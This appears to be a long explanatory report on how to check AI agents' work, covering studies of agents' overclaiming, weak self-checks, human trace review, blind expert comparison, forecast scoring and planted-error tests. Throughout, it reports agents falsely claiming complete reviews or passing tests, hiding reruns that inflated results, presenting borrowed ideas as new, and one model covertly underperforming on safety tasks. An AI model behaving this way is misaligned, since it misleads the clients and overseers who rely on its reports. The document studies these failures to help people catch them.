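Most clients will read the agent's summary of what it did instead of the trace. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such summaries are true. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one requested file unopened. Of the reports from those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading. Most of these falsely claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the unopened files.

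In runs where the agent left files unopened but claimed a complete review, it missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% in runs where it opened every file. In runs where the agent admitted the gap, it missed 77%, but readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the number of files opened, but agents were no more honest about the reviews that remained incomplete. The researchers had made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

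*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from developers' real sessions with coding agents and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. It also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

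Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the line that gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. A reviewer who only confirmed that a check appeared in the trace would have accepted both claims. The reviewer also has to read the result and confirm that the check covered the right version under the right conditions.

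Claims of success deserve the most suspicion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Epoch AI has also found overstated results in agents' research write-ups. Where possible, it is safest to check the result itself. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), accepting agents' reports led to 21 false completions in 56 cases, while checking the actual state at the time of the report led to one.

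In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it. An agent's account can therefore be misleading about the quality of its effort as well as about which steps it took.

### When the trace shows that the agent checked

Agents often write that they have verified their work, and sometimes the trace immediately shows that they haven't. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" although it had searched the test files without running them.

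Even a check that an agent really ran may be weak evidence that its work is correct. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They reconstructed each agent's first complete solution, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own check. The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. Solutions were wrong 93% of the time when the agent's check found an error, but right only 52% of the time when it found none.

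That 52% is low partly because most of the first solutions were wrong. If 90% had been right, checks with the same error rates would have made a clean result about 95% reliable. Checking and repairing also made final solutions right 25 percentage points more often than first ones. But the client should take "verified" in a trace as a sign of effort and look for independent evidence that the answer is right.

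A successful check can also go out of date. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which a database fault came back about once a second, whatever the agent did. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent ran a check that succeeded in the gap before the fault returned, then reported that it had fixed the fault.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Traces of failed work often contain evidence that could have prevented the failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence had reached an agent, but no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, a verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still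 reported the gyms as verified.

The errors typically began early, about 18% of the way through a run. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents tended to change their next action while keeping the false assumption behind it. A reviewer should therefore focus on the initial plan and the first facts the agent wrote down, then look for later observations that conflict with them.

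These percentages are uncertain. Claude annotated the traces, and no human check has yet established how accurate its annotations are. Many of the runs were also short. All of them had failed, and successful runs may also contain many ignored contradictions, so the study can't show how well such contradictions predict failure. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs, but they didn't rerun the agents to test this.

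### Fixed rules and AI verifiers

Long traces are an obvious job for a machine, which can apply fixed rules or use an AI verifier. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, compared the two on files of evidence about changes to computer networks. They took six sound files and made four altered versions of each. Every altered file had one visible defect:

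- it relied on an outdated snapshot
- it attributed a result to a command that wasn't part of the required check
- a later observation contradicted an earlier one
- it presented a summary as raw output from a device

Two small AI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each file three times. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones every time. A rule-based checker accepted the sound files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

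This is good evidence for using rules against known defects, but not for using rules alone. The researchers had written the checker for exactly these four defects, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. The checker would have missed a fifth kind of defect unless that defect also broke one of the same rules. The AI models had to find the defects without a list of what to look for. Larger models might have done better, though asking these two again would evidently not have helped.

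For the market-entry report, a rule-based program can confirm that the agent opened every page it cites, that it retrieved the tariff schedule recently, and that each figure in the text matches the last logged calculation. It can't determine whether the agent had a good reason to dismiss a source.

An AI verifier can do much better with more guidance. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of common misreports. It caught 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was given only a general request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so the list may not explain the whole gain.

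### People reading traces

An alternative is to show the trace to a person. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates websites and displays its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the existing display while the agent did several tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

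The second study tried three ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested the designs on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

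For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links into the full trace. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface (77.1%) and 35 of 48 with the old one (72.9%), a difference that could easily be chance. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. Their confidence also rose, most of all when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

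One likely cause is that the interface put a green tick beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's trace, even if it had not been met. The studies were too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and the time saved is also uncertain. Still, a company that builds such a display should show a tick only after an independent check and make the agent's assumptions easy to see.

### Good records of bad judgement

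A trace is only as trustworthy as whatever writes it, so the software around the agent should record each action and its result, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the record. Even then, the agent's own notes about why it did something may not give the real reason.

A complete and accurate record shows what the agent did, but not whether its conclusions were correct. Suppose the agent did search for product regulations, opened the page about the safety certificate, noted that it "applies to industrial batteries" and moved on. The trace would show a sensible search, an official source and a clear reason for leaving the certificate out. If the regulation also covers home batteries, the recommendation is still ruinous. The adviser can use the trace to find the exact line where the work went wrong, but only if she reads the regulation or already knows what it covers.

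## Comparing the work with hidden answers, expert work and later outcomes

To judge how the agent read the safety regulation, the adviser needs a standard to compare its reading with. A market-entry report has no answer key, but there are substitutes. A tester can give the agent a question that somebody has already answered in private. Experts can compare the agent's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The company can also wait and check the report against what happens.

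### An answer the agent can't look up

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main questions of two research papers that weren't public yet. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

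Conference reviewers who don't know that an AI wrote a paper would be less biased, but their decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, labelled TabPFN, was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model for tables. The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate computing credits, and access to the open web. It could also get comments on its drafts from AI reviewers.

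| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their rented computers, and the graders found their first hypotheses reasonable. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs:

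- The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. They dropped promising ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data.
- They didn't respond creatively to criticism. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, and argued for the remaining days that no such detector could exist.
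- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and the personas agent ended a planned 42 hours of exploration after five.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

The AI reviewers had raised many of the graders' objections but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. This isn't good evidence that AI reviewers can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

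### What two papers can show

Two papers are a tiny sample, since an agent that wrote an acceptable paper 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence, but reply that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots and a repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol. The one difference in the repeat was that GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The papers' low grades, a 1 and a 2, are also much stronger evidence than two narrow rejections would have been.

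The graders may also have preferred their own approach, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. They invite other experts to judge the material they have released, though they are withholding one agent's paper and detailed logs until the human paper is public. Their reply is convincing in this case because hand-picked data and unsupported conclusions are faults under any approach. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal could work, which he called "a huge leap". The graders' preference for their own approach would matter more if an agent had written a good paper using an unfamiliar one.

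Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task in OpenAI's own agent software because the software around the model might have been to blame. They also argue against blaming the short deadline, since the two main runs left resources unused and the graders objected to the choice of experiments rather than their number. However, the test required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results.

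The core team, which designed the test and interpreted the logs, is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. It therefore recruited collaborators with other views and published their disagreements. Some collaborators think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on an early conclusion.

### A hidden method to rediscover

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a hidden answer that gives a number instead of a grade. It asked two models to invent a better way to train language models (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The hidden answer was a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which turns written feedback, such as error messages, into a detailed training signal. Neither model had seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

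The score is the share of the human method's improvement that the agent achieves:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (human method's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scores 50 and the human method 60, an agent that reaches 51.5 has achieved 15% of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, or 35% on a more generous reading. Its method slowed training, and the lower figure reflects this because it compares the methods after similar amounts of time. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

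Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as largely new.

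Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found that their agents gave up attractive claims and reported negative results. They found no sign in the logs that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a metric. Whatever the reason, an agent's honesty on one kind of task is weak evidence about its honesty on another.

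A hidden answer also stops being hidden once models train on it. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had probably trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that models still have difficulty carrying out an idea, even when they don't have to come up with it. But the question no longer works as a test of originality.

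The battery company could run a similar test if it owned a confidential study of another country. It would give the agent the brief it gave the consultants, keep the study out of the agent's files, and have the consultants grade the result. They might favour their own conclusions, so somebody else should check any objection that the agent simply did something differently from them.

### Blind comparison with a professional

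Most professional tasks have no hidden answer, but an agent's work can be compared with a professional's work on the same task. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on real work. Each task includes a request, the professional's own deliverable and usually some reference files.

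For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and files and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits, such as Grok sometimes referring to itself by name.

The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂:

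agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

The experts' agreement was 71%. Graders who chose at random would score at least 50% on this measure, so the chance-corrected figure is at most (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.42. That is far below the 0.82 for the bankers who marked single criteria for Dücker and colleagues. Two competent people can want different things from a slide deck, so the lower figure doesn't mean the experts were careless.

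An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It agreed with them less on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits the bias of AI judges towards models from their own family. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader as a cheap proxy but still recommend human experts.

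Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 GDPval results. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. That model is now several generations old, and OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its much newer GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

More recently, Epoch AI had models do its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard. These results come from one small organisation, but the test has an advantage over GDPval because a model's work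 must meet that standard, not just be better than the alternative.

### Better is not the same as right

Suppose a consultant also writes a market-entry report, and an expert prefers the agent's. Both reports could still omit the safety certificate and lead the company into the same disaster. The expert may miss the omission because comparing two reports draws attention to where they differ.

An expert may also prefer a report for reasons other than its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 won overall on GDPval, where it was particularly good at appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that dealt mostly with layout and formatting, together with some changes to the software, raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points. These are real improvements because clients care about layout, but they don't make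 a revenue forecast more likely to be right.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad each loss is. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. The researchers didn't collect these ratings for winning deliverables, so it isn't known how many of those also contained dangerous errors. Their calculation of the time that AI drafts could save also leaves out the consequences of such errors.

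Wu and colleagues also point out that a preference between two reports doesn't show whether either meets the essential requirements. They therefore combine comparisons with separate scores for each report. In a market analysis, for example, a separate check can establish whether a spending estimate states its assumptions, while a comparison can weigh a forecast of total demand against a breakdown of customer groups. Comparisons also help to reveal changes in quality. On 119 revised reports, the combined method scored 64.2% at recognising whether a revision had made the report better, worse or neither, compared with 37.8% for scoring each report alone.

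GDPval's tasks are also clearer than most real briefs. Experts considered 89% of them well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. A real brief such as "Should we enter this market?" is closer to the shortened instructions than to the originals.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some statements in a report will eventually turn out true or false. If the agent states a probability for each event, the company can calculate its Brier score, the measure of accuracy that Paleka and colleagues used, with each outcome counted as 1 or 0:

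Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Suppose the agent's report makes three forecasts for the coming year:

| Event | Stated probability | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government renews the subsidy | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| A large competitor enters the market | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| Battery cells get cheaper | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |

The score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25.

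The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can reduce only the first term, and minimizes it by stating q. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. A poor forecaster with easy questions can therefore score better than an excellent one with hard questions, so scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

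Kirgis and colleagues' study contains forecasts that can be scored this way. Before sharing any results, they asked twelve collaborators what would happen. The median forecasts were a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, which didn't happen, and a 60% chance that the agents would produce minor findings of interest to the graders, which did. These forecasts score 0.09 and 0.16, for an average of 0.125. But nearly all respondents also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

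Two questions are too few to tell skill from luck. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always predicts 0.7 while another always predicts 0.5. The better forecaster's expected score is 0.04 lower, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions.

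AI forecasters can answer that many questions in minutes, so they are easier to score than human advisers. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, scored 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. Testers who use past events get results immediately, but they have to make sure the model didn't learn the outcomes in training, the problem that spoiled Epoch AI's hidden answer for newer models.

A company can also have an agent forecast its own success. In its GDPval prompt for GPT-5, OpenAI asked the model to rate its confidence that its work was correct from 0 to 100. Someone who later reviews the work can score that number as a forecast. Kirgis and colleagues report from their other tests that leading models succeed at tasks more often than they used to but are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded.

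### Why strategy advice is hard to score

The recommendation is much harder to score than the forecasts behind it. If the battery company enters the market next year, it may take three years to find out whether that was a good idea, and by then it will be using a different agent. The company also makes few decisions of this kind, and a company that enters one market a year would need 84 years to collect 84 cases.

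Even a century of records would show only the results of the options companies chose. If a company enters a market and loses $5 million, it can't observe what staying out would have cost. Perhaps a competitor would have used its profits from that market to attack the company's home market. Advice to stay out is even harder to assess, because nothing visible happens when a company follows it. The record of outcomes is also a biased sample, since companies act mostly on reports that convinced them.

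The company can ask the agent for dated forecasts of events along the way. The agent might give a 90% chance that the authorities accept the company's import application within six months, and a 60% chance that the first dealer signs by autumn. If the authorities then refused the application because a safety certificate was missing, the company would discover the report's worst fault in months instead of years, though only after spending money on the application. The forecasts' scores would show whether the agent understands the market it is advising on, but good scores wouldn't prove that entering the market was better than staying out. Some of the forecasts can be scored only if the company enters.

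### From test tasks to the report on the desk

Hidden answers and professionals' versions exist only for tasks that somebody chose for a test. An agent with a good record on those tasks may still have got the adviser's report wrong. Test tasks may also differ from real work in important ways. Kirgis and colleagues note that an earlier agent with a similar set-up built and released an iPhone app by itself, so its success there would have been a poor guide to how such agents do at research. They argue that shadow evaluations complement tests with automatic scoring, and that testers can repeat them with new unpublished papers as models improve.

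A practical test for a company uses tasks that resemble its own decisions and give the agent a chance to make the kind of error the company fears most. Suppose the battery company's lawyers know of ten countries where an obscure rule would block a new importer. The company could ask the agent for a market-entry report on each, without mentioning regulation, and count how often it finds the rule. The rules can be public, because the test is whether the agent looks for them unprompted. If it finds seven of the ten, its true rate could still be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. This estimate is rough, but it measures omissions directly and would give the adviser reason to look up the regulations herself.

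## How many errors human reviewers catch, and what helps them

If the adviser looks up the regulations herself, she becomes the last check on the report. Most of the other methods also rely on a person to decide whether a flagged claim or an odd entry in a trace is wrong. But in experiments, reviewers often miss more than half of the errors that researchers plant, and some tools meant to help reviewers mainly make them more confident.

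### Errors that reached readers

In June 2026 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents that it had published in October 2025. The bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and the UK's National Health Service had told the Financial Times that they disputed KPMG's account of their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", according to International Accounting Bulletin.

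GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to a real source. GPTZero's investigators identified likely sources for 33 of the 45, and judged that 12 of those sources supported the report's claims, seven partly supported them and 14 didn't. One of the 14 used "agents" to mean human staff.

GPTZero sells the citation checker it used, and it counts a real source with a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination, so its figures may overstate how bad the citations are. But the four organisations' denials don't depend on those figures. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the report. KPMG replied, in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, that it was reviewing the circumstances and expects its staff to validate content and verify sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the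 extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed.

A similar dispute followed in November over a 2025 paper on agricultural policy by Accenture's African arm and IE University. GPTZero flagged 15 of its 89 citations, according to Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). The other 16 citations counted in that headline come from two papers by Accenture researchers that weren't official company publications. Some of the flagged citations may be real works with a wrong date or author. GPTZero also found errors of substance. The agricultural paper said AI had detected a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but the cited study was about Africa.

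Accenture told the Financial Times that it had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. It promised a corrected version. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources. Faulty citations alone don't show whether AI was responsible, since people and ordinary reference software also make mistakes. Either way, a reviewer who opened the cocoa study would have noticed the wrong continent.

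These cases show that serious errors get published, but not how many errors reviewers catch, because nobody outside the firms knows how many reviewers removed before publication, or whether anybody reviewed the reports at all. Errors did get past reviewers at NeurIPS, the AI conference. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero examined more than 4,000 accepted papers and found invented citations in at least 53, although each had three or more reviewers. Many reviewers probably never looked up the references, because their main job was to judge the research.

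### What a survey of beliefs can show

An escaped error is a mistake still in the deliverable when someone uses it. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of finance professionals believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had.

The survey measured the beliefs of individual people, although the headline suggests it counted firms. Of those who believed an error had escaped, 46% chose the description "probably, but no one noticed", which is a guess. The 38% who were confident that no error had escaped may also be wrong, since they would be just as confident if an error had gone unnoticed. Macabacus, which published the survey, sells software to finance teams and surveyed its own users. Randall's article doesn't give the number who replied.

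The 62% is a share of people, so it doesn't show that most deliverables contain errors, even if every respondent's belief is correct. Suppose each person sends out 200 AI-assisted documents a year, and one in 200 contains an error that checking missed. The share of people who send at least one such document in a year is then 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The survey is better evidence of how much people trust their own checks. About 85% of respondents spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it goes to a client, and most still think an error got through.

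### Planting errors

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. It inserts known mistakes into a report it has already checked thoroughly and gives the altered copy to a reviewer who doesn't know where they are. Her review shows what share of the planted errors she catches and how often she flags something that was correct. The company should vary the mistakes, for instance by changing a figure, presenting a correlation as a cause and, to test whether she notices omissions, deleting the paragraph about a safety certificate.

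A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she finds six out of ten, her true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers this way. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of several papers. On average, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine in the first paper, and short training courses made little difference. So the specialists who correctly judged only 61% of Huang and colleagues' hidden claims were evidently not unusual.

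In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) instead planted errors in an AI judge's verdicts, changing some scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the judge could be wrong, but didn't mention the altered scores.

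The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors. An expert caught an error if they rated their agreement with the judge's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They also rejected 10% of the judge's correct scores. These rates depend on the cut-off, since an expert who was suspicious enough to answer 3 counts as having missed the error.

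A reviewer with the same rates who checked the 120 claims in the market-entry report would catch two or three of the six wrong ones and flag about 11 of the sound ones, so fewer than one in five of her flags would be right. Teaching videos are very different from a report, though, and the researchers excluded errors that required outside knowledge to detect, which are common in real reports.

The experts seldom changed their own scores. They changed 21% of them when the judge's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping their score was often the right response to a planted error, because they had formed it before seeing the judge's. A reviewer who starts by reading a finished report has no earlier judgement to rely on.

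### Professionals who follow wrong advice

People over-rely on AI when they accept a mistake from it that they would probably have avoided by working alone. In an early experiment on this, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. On tasks that suited the model, however, consultants did better with it.

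Training people to use AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. One group saw only correct advice, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The doctors didn't filter out all of the errors, but the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice because it had no group that worked unaided.

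Reliance on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, by Budzyń and colleagues, followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

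One remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people liked those designs least. The battery company could ask its adviser to write down the main obstacles to entering the country before she opens the agent's report. If safety rules are on her list, she will notice that the report omits them.

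### Estimating what two reviewers missed

If nobody has planted any errors, a company can still estimate how many remain by having two people review the same report separately. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and count how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds ten errors, reviewer B finds eight, and four are on both lists. A found four of B's eight, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. As she found ten, there should be about 20:

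estimated total = (errors A finds × errors B finds) / errors both find = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together they found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different errors, so about six are still in the report. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation puts the total between the 14 already found and about 27. The company should remove false alarms before calculating. If two of A's ten "errors" turn out to be correct claims that B didn't flag, the estimated total falls to 8 × 8 / 4 = 16.

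The formula assumes that A is no more likely to find an error because B found it. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a report contains 20 easy errors, which each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
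| In the report | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |

The estimate is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 errors in total. The reviewers have found 23 different errors, so they would conclude that only two remain, when 17 do. The overlap is large because both reviewers found the same easy errors, but it could be mistaken for evidence of thorough reviewing.

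An error that neither reviewer can recognise doesn't affect the estimate. One of Dong and colleagues' videos placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. More reviewers with the same background would not have helped. Any number of market analysts could miss the safety certificate in the same way.

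Using AI can also give reviewers the same blind spots. If A and B both read the same AI's list of suspected errors first, each might find 12 errors, 11 of them the same. The estimate would be 12 × 12 / 11, or about 13, which is the number they have already found between them, so it would leave out any errors they both missed. The company should get the two independent lists before it shows either reviewer the AI's, and choose reviewers with different knowledge. But if their jobs hardly overlap, the estimate becomes too high. A lawyer who checks only regulations and an accountant who checks only sums may find no errors in common, and then the formula would divide by zero.

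### Critiques written by AI

The most direct aid is a critique. A language model lists the faults it suspects in the agent's work, with the passage and its reasons for each, and the reviewer decides which are real. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to do this for code, partly on bugs people had planted. It caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but it also invented some. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

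This improved accuracy, and the people contributed mostly by rejecting false alarms. False alarms are easier to reject with code, because a programmer can run it to see whether a bug exists. A critique that calls a revenue forecast "optimistic" gives the reviewer much less to test.

Dong and colleagues tested the same kind of help on teaching videos. Where the AI judge's scores were left unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw its scores and comments. But the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, and no group rescored the videos without AI. When the researchers used the experts' own original scores as the standard, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

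Agreement among the experts also rose, from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI does help experts judge more consistently, as Dong and colleagues conclude, but the rise isn't evidence of better judgement. People who have read the same comments would tend to agree more even if the comments were wrong.

### Two models argue before a person

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally able opponent can point out what is wrong with it. That person then has to follow only the disputed points, which may be possible even when they can't check all of the work.

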